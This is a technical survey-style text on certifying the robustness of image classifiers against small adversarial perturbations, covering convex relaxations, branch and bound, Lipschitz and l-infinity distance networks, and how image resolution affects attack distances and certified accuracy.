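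Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network avoids this failure. Any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has a point on the line x = y near which each ReLU either changes state only on that line or doesn't change state at all. They show that, near this point, a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y) can replace the network without loosening the triangle bound. The only function of this form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), and its triangle bound is inexact. Because the triangle is the tightest region for one ReLU, the result covers every relaxation that treats ReLUs separately.

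This theorem establishes a difference between one input and two, but not how errors grow from thousands of inputs to hundreds of thousands. It also applies only to exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds as close to exact as desired.

For a particular network, however, the error can grow with the number of inputs. A network can find the largest of d numbers by comparing the first two, then comparing the result with the third, and so on. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the computed upper bounds are:

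| Number of inputs | True maximum | Interval bound | Triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 13.3 |

With d inputs, the interval bound equals d, and the triangle bound grows roughly like √(2d). Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that a fairly weak multi-neuron relaxation gives exactly 1 for any number of inputs. This relaxation bounds the ReLU using y as well as x − y. Since x is at most 1, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y, so y + ReLU(x − y) is at most 1.

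Multi-neuron relaxations can give a lower bound that is too low, even when they describe each layer as precisely as a convex region can. In an example from the same paper, a layer and its ReLUs map a square of inputs to a set that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on that set. Any convex region that contains both points also contains (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

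Multiplying the final weights by a large number makes this error arbitrarily large. Mao, Zhang and Vechev extend the result to relaxations that jointly handle any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them. They also prove that every piecewise linear function can be represented by a network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction requires knowing the true range in advance, so it is not a practical way to certify a network.

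### Splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs

When a relaxation is too loose to certify an image, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. The image is robust if the verifier certifies every case, and the search can stop early if it finds an adversarial example.

The most direct way to tighten the bounds is to split the input region by halving the interval of one input value. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, found this highly effective on small problems with few inputs, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs. Narrower input intervals tighten the bounds in every layer, and the splits can never contradict one another.

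The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs that need splitting. Halving the interval of every input creates 32 cases for five inputs, about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image and about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image. Each split also narrows the output range less as the number of inputs, d, grows. For a linear score whose weights have equal magnitude, halving one input's interval narrows the range by a fraction of 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs, 0.016% for a 32 × 32 colour image and 0.0003% for a 224 × 224 one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes input splitting as intractable for image classification.

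Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on undecided ReLUs. One case assumes the ReLU's input is negative, so its output is zero, and the other assumes the input is positive, so the output equals the input. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so its relaxation error disappears. Its input usually depends on many pixels, so one split restricts many input dimensions at once, as *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) points out.

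A network can have many more ReLUs than inputs. The larger MNIST network that Bunel and colleagues tested has 784 inputs and 4,804 ReLUs. Splitting on ReLUs is still better than splitting on inputs because most ReLUs have a known sign within the budget and need no split. Once every sign is known, the network is linear and its range is easy to compute exactly, whereas halving every input interval may still leave undecided ReLUs. The constraint added on each side of a ReLU split can also settle the signs of other ReLUs, which removes whole branches of the search.

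Splitting on ReLUs guarantees an answer, given enough time, only if the activation function is piecewise linear. Splitting on a smooth function such as the sigmoid can tighten the bounds but cannot make the network linear. Input splitting works with any activation, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes. Both kinds of splitting remain in use, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes them in work on neural networks that control physical systems.

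The search is still exponential in the worst case, with up to 2ᴺ combinations for N undecided ReLUs. Tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems a verifier has to examine. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that, under their stopping rules, the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation never needs more subproblems in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. Smaller budgets also help because they leave fewer ReLUs undecided. But if the share of undecided ReLUs stays constant, N grows in proportion to d in a convolutional network.

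## Lipschitz networks and the price of changing norm

A Lipschitz network needs no search over undecided ReLUs and no noisy copies, because its certificate comes from a single run. Suppose the network turns an image into a vector of class scores and has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most L. A perturbation of length ε then moves the score vector by at most Lε. The margin M is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The shortest way for an attacker to close it is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise its rival by M/2, which moves the score vector by √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2. The answer therefore stays constant for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

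R = M/(√2 · L).

In the ℓ∞ norm, the same change to the scores has size M/2, so the radius is M/(2L), with L now measured in ℓ∞. Brau and colleagues state the certificate for every ℓp norm, and only the constant in front of L changes. The input dimension d does not appear in any version.

A large margin means little if L is large or unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 for one CIFAR-10 image, and it falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image. The value used for L must also be a true upper bound, because an underestimate inflates the certified radius. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which a certifier, because of flaws in its code, reported 98.42%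 of MNIST test images as robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

Gaussian smoothing is a special case of the margin certificate. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each smoothed class probability gives a score with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. A perturbation of ℓ2 size ε changes the gap between two such scores by at most 2ε/σ, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues. With either certificate, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

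### What a budget of 36/255 allows

Papers on Lipschitz networks commonly use an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. It looks like the ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, but it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, to about 0.141. The attacker can change one colour value by 36 grey levels, 36 values by 6 levels each, or 1,296 values by one level each. How much of the image that covers depends on its size:

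| Image size | Root-mean-square change per value | Share of values that can change by one level |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.65 grey levels | 42% |
| 64 × 64 | 0.32 grey levels | 11% |
| 224 × 224 | 0.09 grey levels | 0.9% |

The middle column, R/√d, is also the ℓ∞ radius that the budget guarantees. It is below one grey level at all three sizes, so a certificate at 36/255 gives no ℓ∞ guarantee for stored 8-bit images.

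Certified accuracies at 36/255 are therefore not directly comparable across image sizes. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by copying pixels makes the matching budget seven times as large, or 0.99. Work on ImageNet often uses an ℓ2 budget of 1, a convention from randomized smoothing, which happens to allow almost the same change per value (0.66 grey levels) as 36/255 does on CIFAR-10.

### LipNeXt's results in grey levels

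LipNeXt, the billion-parameter network of Hu and colleagues, is built to be 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve Euclidean length, but they can still increase the largest change in any one coordinate. In the four-pixel example, changes of 2 grey levels became changes of 4. Bounding the ℓ∞ constant layer by layer would multiply these factors together and give a loose bound, so the practical way to get an ℓ∞ guarantee is to divide the certified ℓ2 radius R by √d.

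Before classifying, LipNeXt reduces each channel to its ℓ2 norm over all positions. If the image's width and height double and the features keep the same magnitude at each position, this norm doubles. The margin can therefore grow in proportion to the image's side length, as required for the ℓ2 radius to scale with √d.

The table shows results for the 256-million-parameter version on the three smaller datasets and the two-billion-parameter version on ImageNet, all trained without synthetic images. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Hu and colleagues do not state the input size for ImageNet, so the conversion assumes the usual 224 × 224.

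| Dataset | Image size | ℓ2 budget | Change per value (grey levels) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 36/255 | 0.65 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 72/255 | 1.30 | 85.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 108/255 | 1.95 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 36/255 | 0.65 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 72/255 | 1.30 | 57.4% | 31.9% |
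| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 108/255 | 1.95 | 57.4% | 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 36/255 | 0.32 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 72/255 | 0.65 | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 108/255 | 0.97 | 45.5% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 36/255 | 0.09 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 1 | 0.66 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy is higher on ImageNet (41.2%) than on TinyImageNet (35.0%), even though ImageNet has five times as many classes. However, the same radius allows a perturbation 3.5 times smaller per input value on ImageNet, and the ImageNet network is about eight times as large. When the perturbation is roughly 0.65 grey levels per value on every dataset, certified accuracy is 73.2% on CIFAR-10, 44.1% on CIFAR-100, 25.9% on TinyImageNet and 22.4% on ImageNet. Accuracy falls as the number of classes rises, so this comparison can't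 show whether resolution itself helps or hurts.

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, because Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Training for the larger test radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points. Network size also still matters at this scale. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Randomized smoothing had certified 37% on full ImageNet at the same radius in 2019, so the deterministic certificate still comes with considerably lower accuracy.

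These results are weaker when converted to ℓ∞ guarantees. At 32 × 32, covering a change of one grey level in every value takes an ℓ2 radius of about 55/255, so the 58.8% certified on CIFAR-10 at 72/255 also holds at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Covering two levels takes about 111/255, slightly more than the largest ℓ2 budget in the table, so LipNeXt's converted accuracy at 2/255 is at most 43.3%, or 55.8% for a larger version trained with synthetic images. The best ReLU network trained for that ℓ∞ budget reaches 65.08%. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the same comparison is at most 18.0% against 28.19%. On ImageNet, a one-level guarantee needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, which is larger than either reported budget.

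In return, LipNeXt's certificates also cover large changes to a few pixels.

### A unit that measures the largest difference

A network avoids the factor of √d if it is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ from the start. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, built one from units that compute

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

Each unit stores a pattern w and returns the largest absolute difference between its inputs and that pattern, plus a constant b. With inputs of 100, 120, 90 and 110 and a stored pattern of 105, 100, 95 and 110, the differences are 5, 20, 5 and 0, so the unit returns 20 if b is zero. If every input changes by at most 2 grey levels, each difference changes by at most 2, and so does the unit's output. This limit is the same for four inputs as for 150,528.

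No unit's output can change by more than the largest change in its inputs, so a chain of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. The last layer has one unit per class, and the network predicts the class whose stored pattern is nearest. The certified ℓ∞ radius is half the margin. A linear unit's output can change by more than any of its inputs does, because it adds up their changes, whereas a distance unit takes only the largest difference between its inputs and its stored pattern.

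### Why ordinary linear layers fall short

A simpler way to make every layer 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ is to keep linear units and require the absolute values of each unit's weights to sum to at most 1. But each unit then becomes a kind of weighted average, which can't respond strongly to one input among many.

Suppose a classifier has to separate an all-black image from d others that each have a single value of 1. Images with different labels are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a radius of ½ is possible. Setting value i to 1 changes a first-layer unit by at most |wᵢ|. These changes sum to at most 1 over the d images, so they average at most 1/d. Later layers take weighted averages again, and a 1-Lipschitz activation can't enlarge a change, so each class score also moves by at most 1/d on average. The difference between the two scores therefore moves by at most 2/d for at least one of the images.

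For both that image and the black one to have a certified radius of r, the score difference must change by 4r, from 2r in favour of one class to 2r in favour of the other. Hence r ≤ 1/(2d), or 0.04 grey levels at 32 × 32 and 0.0008 at 224 × 224. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that every non-constant yes-or-no rule that depends only on how many inputs are 1 has a dataset with this limit. The limit holds for networks of any depth and width, with any 1-Lipschitz activation applied to each value separately.

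The limit falls faster than 1/√d, but a photograph's class rarely depends on a single value. When the evidence is spread evenly over the image, as with average brightness, a weighted average keeps all of it. The theorem also covers only networks whose Lipschitz constant is bounded layer by layer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues expect that standard networks could avoid the limit with a more careful bound on the whole network, though certification would be slower.

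The distance unit avoids this limitation. If every entry of w is −c for a large enough c, and b is −c, the unit returns the largest entry of its input and so separates the black image from the others with the full radius of ½. Zhang, Cai and colleagues prove that networks of these units, with layers no wider than d + 2, can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ on a bounded set of inputs.

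An older design, the MaxMin network, keeps the restricted linear layers but sorts their outputs in pairs. It can find the largest of d inputs only by successive comparisons, so the depth it needs grows with d. According to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, it needs more than 12 layers for a 32 × 32 colour image and more than 18 at 224 × 224, whereas earlier work had used no more than four because deep versions are hard to train. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, a MaxMin network had 97.0% ordinary accuracy but only 2.0% certified accuracy.

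### Training, and the largest images so far

Taking a maximum slows learning. A distance unit's output depends only on the input that differs most from its weight, so only that weight receives a gradient. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that direct training updated less than 1% of the parameters in a full pass over the data. They instead start with an ℓp distance at p = 8, which depends on all the inputs, raise p gradually to 1,000, and finish at infinity. The network is 1-Lipschitz only in the final stage. They also had to drop the rescaling step of batch normalisation, a standard aid to training, because it changes the Lipschitz constant.

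*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) kept the same kind of network but changed the training. In the comparison by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%. On TinyImageNet, however, the new training gave only 11.04%, and they found that it did not suit datasets with many classes.

Their design, SortNet, uses the smaller differences as well as the largest. Each unit adds a separate constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and forms a weighted sum with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. If each input changes by at most ε, so does each sorted value, and the weights sum to at most 1, so the unit is still 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. With ρ = 0, the unit reduces to the distance unit. In the example above, ρ = 0.5 gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.125 × 5, or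 about 11.9. Training avoids sorting by dropping each input with probability ρ and taking the largest remaining value, which gives the same sum on average.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.46% | 94.64% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.72% | 57.83% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% |
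| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 25.69% | 21.57% | 18.18% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1/255 | 14.79% | 11.93% | 9.54% |

These are SortNet's best results in the 2022 paper. For TinyImageNet, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the SortNet layers are followed by a small ordinary network, which is certified with interval bounds.

SortNet's certificates miss few robust images. Even on ImageNet, its accuracy under attack is only 2.4 points above its certified accuracy, and it certifies about 65% of the images it classifies correctly. De Palma's ReLU network certifies only 49% of its correctly classified images at the same budget and image size, but it certifies more images overall because its ordinary accuracy is almost twice as high. SortNet's certified accuracy on the larger datasets is therefore limited mainly by its ordinary accuracy.

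The largest images in these experiments come from the 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues cropped TinyImageNet to 56 × 56. Their networks connect every input to each of 5,120 units in the first layer, which takes about 16 million weights at 32 × 32, 48 million at 56 × 56 and 771 million at 224 × 224. The number of weights in this layer therefore grows in proportion to d, even though the certificate does not contain d. A convolutional design would remove most of this growth, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues list how to build a good one among their open questions. *Lipschitz Thinking*, the 2026 survey by Brau and colleagues, gives a certificate that holds in any ℓp norm, but the layers it reviews control the ℓ2 constant, and it does not discuss ℓ∞-distance networks or SortNet.

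## Whether higher resolution makes images easier to attack

If the distance to the nearest adversarial example has to shrink as images gain pixels, a better proof method can't help. Some theorems suggest that this distance must shrink for every classifier, while other work attributes the shrinking to how people build and train networks.

The measurements also depend on the unit, because a perturbation's ℓ2 length can rise with resolution while its change per value falls.

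### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the volume lies close to any set that fills at least half of the space, a property called concentration of measure. In the cube of all images with values from 0 to 1, at least 99.4% of the volume lies within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from any such set. This bound is the same for every input dimension d, while the typical distance between two random points grows from 23 at 32 × 32 to 158 at 224 × 224.

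A classifier that separates bright images from dark ones by average brightness is a simple example. If every value is random and independent, the average of a 224 × 224 image typically differs from mid-grey by only 0.19 grey levels. Almost every random image is therefore near the classifier's threshold, at a typical ℓ2 distance of 0.29 regardless of image size.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this geometry into a theorem about all classifiers. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest value of the class's probability density, where a uniform distribution has density 1. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least

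1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published statement has 2πε² in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this misprint using the proof.

In the proof, the part of the cube that the classifier assigns to other classes fills at least half of the volume, so all but exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume lies within ε of that part. Only images in the small remainder are safe, and if a class has density at most U, the probability that one of its images falls there is at most U times the remainder's volume.

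The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. Consider a classifier that compares a single pixel value with one half. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change its output only on images where that value is within 8 grey levels of the threshold, however many other pixels the image has. So no theorem that covers every classifier can show that most images have ℓ∞ adversarial examples at that budget, even when the images are uniform noise.

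### How much volume a class fills

The theorem gives a useful guarantee only if U is moderate, and even a mild restriction on the images makes U enormous. Suppose no value in a class of images exceeds 0.9. The class then fills at most 0.9^d of the cube, or about 10⁻¹⁴¹ at 32 × 32, so U is at least the inverse of that fraction. The theorem gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 10 at 32 × 32 and 71 at 224 × 224. Either distance amounts to changing every value by more than 46 grey levels.

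A classifier can be robust only if at least one class is concentrated in a small volume. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, scale images to fit in a ball of radius 1, so that a fixed ε means the same root-mean-square change per value at every resolution. They prove that if a classifier's error under attack is at most δ, then at least one class has all but δ of its probability in a set that fills at most e^(−dε) of the region the classifier assigns to it, where d is the number of values in an image. The set is this small because trimming a region by ε on all sides removes nearly all of its volume when d is large. For an ℓ2 attack as long as a change of 8 grey levels in every value, the bound is about 10⁻⁴² at 32 × 32 and 10⁻²⁰⁵¹ at 224 × 224.

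Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart that little of any class's probability lies within 2ε of the sets that hold the others.

In one of their examples, the images lie on a sphere. One class surrounds a pole, with its angle from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 radians, and the other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at 0.1 radians separates them. For a perturbation budget of 0.01, 90% of the polar class is safe in any number of dimensions, and nearly all of the other class lies around the equator, far from the boundary. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply because the density at the pole is infinite.

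A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems in which the data are sufficient to identify a robust classifier and ordinary learning is efficient, but a broad class of algorithms, those that learn only from statistical averages over the data, cannot find the robust classifier efficiently.

### Enlarged digits and photographs

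Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of size alone by copying each pixel of an MNIST digit into a b × b block. They prove that this makes the digits fundamentally neither easier nor harder to attack. If every classifier for the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for some share of a class, then every classifier for the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share, and the converse also holds. They prove this by copying perturbations up to the larger size and averaging them down to the smaller one.

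Without adversarial training, the classifiers did not reach this limit. Those for enlarged digits were far easier to fool than the one for the original digits, although only the fully connected layer differed. With adversarial training, the ℓ2 perturbations needed to fool the classifiers doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers.

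Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. Both datasets have ten classes and almost the same input dimension (3,136 and 3,072), but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the greater complexity of the photographs, which spreads each class over more of the cube. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not measure the spread.

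In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) attribute the increase in vulnerability with input dimension d to the network. A small ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises the training loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss's gradient, just as it can shift a linear classifier's output by ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights. Standard initialisation keeps signals at a constant strength from layer to layer by giving each weight a typical size of 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to its unit. They prove that the gradient then has entries of about 1/√d, so its ℓ1 norm, and therefore the effect of the attack, grows like √d, while its ℓ2 norm stays constant. The result holds for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks of nearly any layout, before training.

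Related theorems show that networks with random weights have adversarial examples. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025), fully connected networks of this kind typically have them within an ℓ2 distance of about 1/√d times the image's length. That length grows like √d, so the distance is also roughly constant. Daniely extends the result to convolutional networks, but in the extension d is the number of channels at each position. A colour image has only three channels, so the extension gives little information about resolution.

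To see whether training removes the effect, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. They trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size and spread out the convolution kernels to cover the same part of the scene. After ordinary training, gradient norms and vulnerability on test images still grew like √d, while accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size. On the training images, gradient norms became independent of size, apparently because the networks had learned to be insensitive to small changes around those images but not around new ones.

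Adversarial training reduced the growth in vulnerability with image size, and strong enough training removed it. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then the same at all four sizes, as if the network had first shrunk the image back to 32 × 32. Accuracy began to fall at about the training strength where the dependence on size disappeared. The attacks were tiny, about 0.2 grey levels, a range in which the gradient predicts the damage well. The results don't cover the budgets of 2 to 8 levels common in certification.

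The same paper also proves that replacing strided layers, which skip positions, with average pooling makes the initial gradients smaller. If average pooling does all of the downsampling, the ℓ1 norm of these gradients no longer grows with d. In a test with 20 trained networks per design, networks with average pooling were more robust than those with striding or max pooling at similar accuracy. The benefit was smaller than predicted because training increased the gradients about tenfold.

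### The same scenes at four resolutions

Copied pixels add no detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead started from large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which changes d by a factor of 39 while the subject stays the same. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of seeds from 15 kinds of vegetable.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
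- ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

They combined four architectures with four regimes: ordinary training, adversarial training, input JPEG compression, and input denoising. They used a separate network for each resolution and dataset, for a total of 192. One architecture places a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder that resizes every input to 224 × 224, so its internal resolution did not vary.

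Before attacking the networks, the researchers estimated how much volume each class fills. They drew a box around the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/d, where d is the input dimension. If λ were constant, the volume would shrink exponentially with d, but between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 on VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB. On VegSeed, the box's typical side fell from 45% of the pixel range to 5%.

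The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information at volumes this small. Even at λ = 0.8, it guarantees nothing for changes smaller than about 129 grey levels per value. The necessary condition of Pal and colleagues appears to hold, but the estimates don't show that the classes are well separated. A box around a whole dataset shrinks almost as fast, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31 on VegSeed, so most of the shrinkage is common to all the classes. The estimates at 96 × 96 are probably also too high, because they use only about 30,000 augmented copies per class, barely more than the 27,648 input values, and a box fitted to so few images tends to be too thin.

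The attack follows the gradient in small steps and stops at the first misclassification, with step sizes tuned to keep the ℓ2 distortion low. For each network, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the mean squared error (the average squared change per value) within which the attack succeeds on 90% of the correctly classified test images. They compare the most robust network at each resolution. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this error fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and over 20-fold on ResynthDB. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension grows.

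### Converting the results to distances

The conclusion looks different in ℓ2 length, which is the square root of d times the mean squared error. For the most robust network in each case, the figures convert as follows:

| Dataset | Measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Change per value (grey levels) | 6.59 | 2.55 | 2.19 | 1.68 |
| VegSeed | ℓ2 length | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
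| Food-30 | Change per value (grey levels) | 4.53 | 3.11 | 2.37 | 1.92 |
| Food-30 | ℓ2 length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB | Change per value (grey levels) | 2.15 | 1.56 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| ResynthDB | ℓ2 length | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

On all three datasets, the change per value needed for an attack falls as resolution rises, but the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is greater at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64. The larger images are therefore somewhat harder to attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget. They are easier to attack only if the budget grows with the image's side length, as it does when the change per value is fixed.

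The length still grows less than downsampling could achieve. The Food-30 rows all come from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and its mean squared error falls from 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ at 400. A 400-pixel classifier could instead shrink each image to 64 pixels and apply the network trained at that size. With ideal pooling, the change per value would stay at 4.53 grey levels, and the length needed would grow 6.25-fold, from 1.97 to about 12.3. The network trained at 400 pixels reaches a length of only 5.22. The prediction is approximate because 400 is not a multiple of 64, but at 256 pixels, where the blocks fit exactly, the predicted length is 7.9 and the measured length is 4.12.

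On ResynthDB, the same architecture with adversarial training did even worse, and its ℓ2 length fell from 0.80 to 0.32 as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when the task depends on weak cues, as the traces of an image generator probably are. An ℓ∞ attacker can erase such cues at any resolution, as with the faint checkerboard texture. But weak cues can't explain why the ℓ2 length fell, because pooling the larger images down to 64 pixels and applying the 64-pixel network would have raised it to about 5.

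These shortfalls seem to come from training, because the large networks could have behaved like a pooled small one but learned something more fragile. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on Food-30 shows the same pattern. The length grows from 0.41 to 0.91, whereas it would be expected to stay constant for an untrained network and would grow much more with pooling.

The training attacks may also have been too weak at high resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report a single setting for adversarial training, with up to 200 steps of size 0.01. If the step size is an ℓ2 length, as is usual for this kind of attack, no training example moved farther than 2.0. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change of 4.6 grey levels per value at 64 × 64 but only 0.74 at 400 × 400. Training with larger perturbations for larger images might close part of the gap, which would agree with the results on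 enlarged digits and CIFAR-10 images.

The high-resolution networks were more fragile, but they typically classified more clean images correctly than the networks for small images, so they could still have the higher accuracy under attack at very small perturbations. The difference in clean accuracy also affects the 90% threshold, which covers only correctly classified images. A network that classifies more of the difficult images correctly adds images to this group that are probably close to a decision boundary.

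Two other experiments found that real detail can help. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a 12-class dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 and trained networks on both these and shrunken copies. Adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at full resolution. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that testing on larger images improved accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at a fixed budget. They call this surprising, because the same budget permits a stronger attack on an image with more pixels.

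Singh and colleagues also raised accuracy under attack from 37.1% to 48.6% by changing only the training. They started from a network pretrained on clean images, added heavy augmentation and trained for longer, while keeping the same architecture, 224 × 224 images and perturbation budget of 4/255. A difference of that size between two resolutions could therefore come from how well the training recipe suits each one.

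Forcing a particular wrong label takes a larger perturbation than forcing any wrong label, but the ratio between the two tends to fall as resolution rises. On Food-30, the mean squared error for a targeted attack was 3.6 times that of an untargeted one at 64 × 64 and 2.6 times at 400 × 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio was slightly higher at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64. The untargeted figures limit what a certificate can guarantee, because it must rule out every wrong label.

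### What an attack can establish

Because an attack can miss nearer adversarial examples, the measured lengths are only upper bounds on the true robust radii, which may follow a different trend across resolutions. If the attack worked less well on small images than on large ones, the true distances for small images would be shorter than measured, and the true decline in change per value would be smaller than it appears. JPEG compression and denoising can also make gradient-based attacks less effective without making the classifier more robust.

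The ceilings are still useful for certification. At 400 × 400, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 5.43 to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. On Food-30, the attack found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 5.22 for 90% of the images that the most robust network classified correctly, so no ℓ2 certificate for that network can cover 2/255 on more than about 10% of those images. A direct ℓ∞ certificate might cover more of them, because an ℓ2 attack can change some values by much more than two grey levels.

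## Carrying a certificate through a downsampling step

A classifier for 224 × 224 images can shrink each image to 32 × 32 and pass it to a network certified at that size. The certificate covers perturbations of the small image, but the attacker perturbs the large one. Converting the certificate to the large image requires one number, the maximum factor by which resizing can enlarge a perturbation.

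### The rule

Most resizing methods compute each new pixel as a fixed weighted sum of old ones, so a matrix A can represent the step. If g is the classifier for small images, the combined classifier is f(x) = g(Ax). A perturbation δ of the large image changes the input to g by Aδ, because A(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ.

The operator norm ‖A‖ is the largest possible value of ‖Aδ‖/‖δ‖, with both lengths measured in the chosen norm. It is the Lipschitz constant of the resizing step. If g has a certified radius of r at Ax, then Aδ stays within that radius whenever

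‖δ‖ < r/‖A‖,

so r/‖A‖ is a certified radius for f at x. The argument uses only the fact that g's answer is constant within r. It therefore holds for any classifier and any certification method, and a probabilistic certificate keeps its failure probability.

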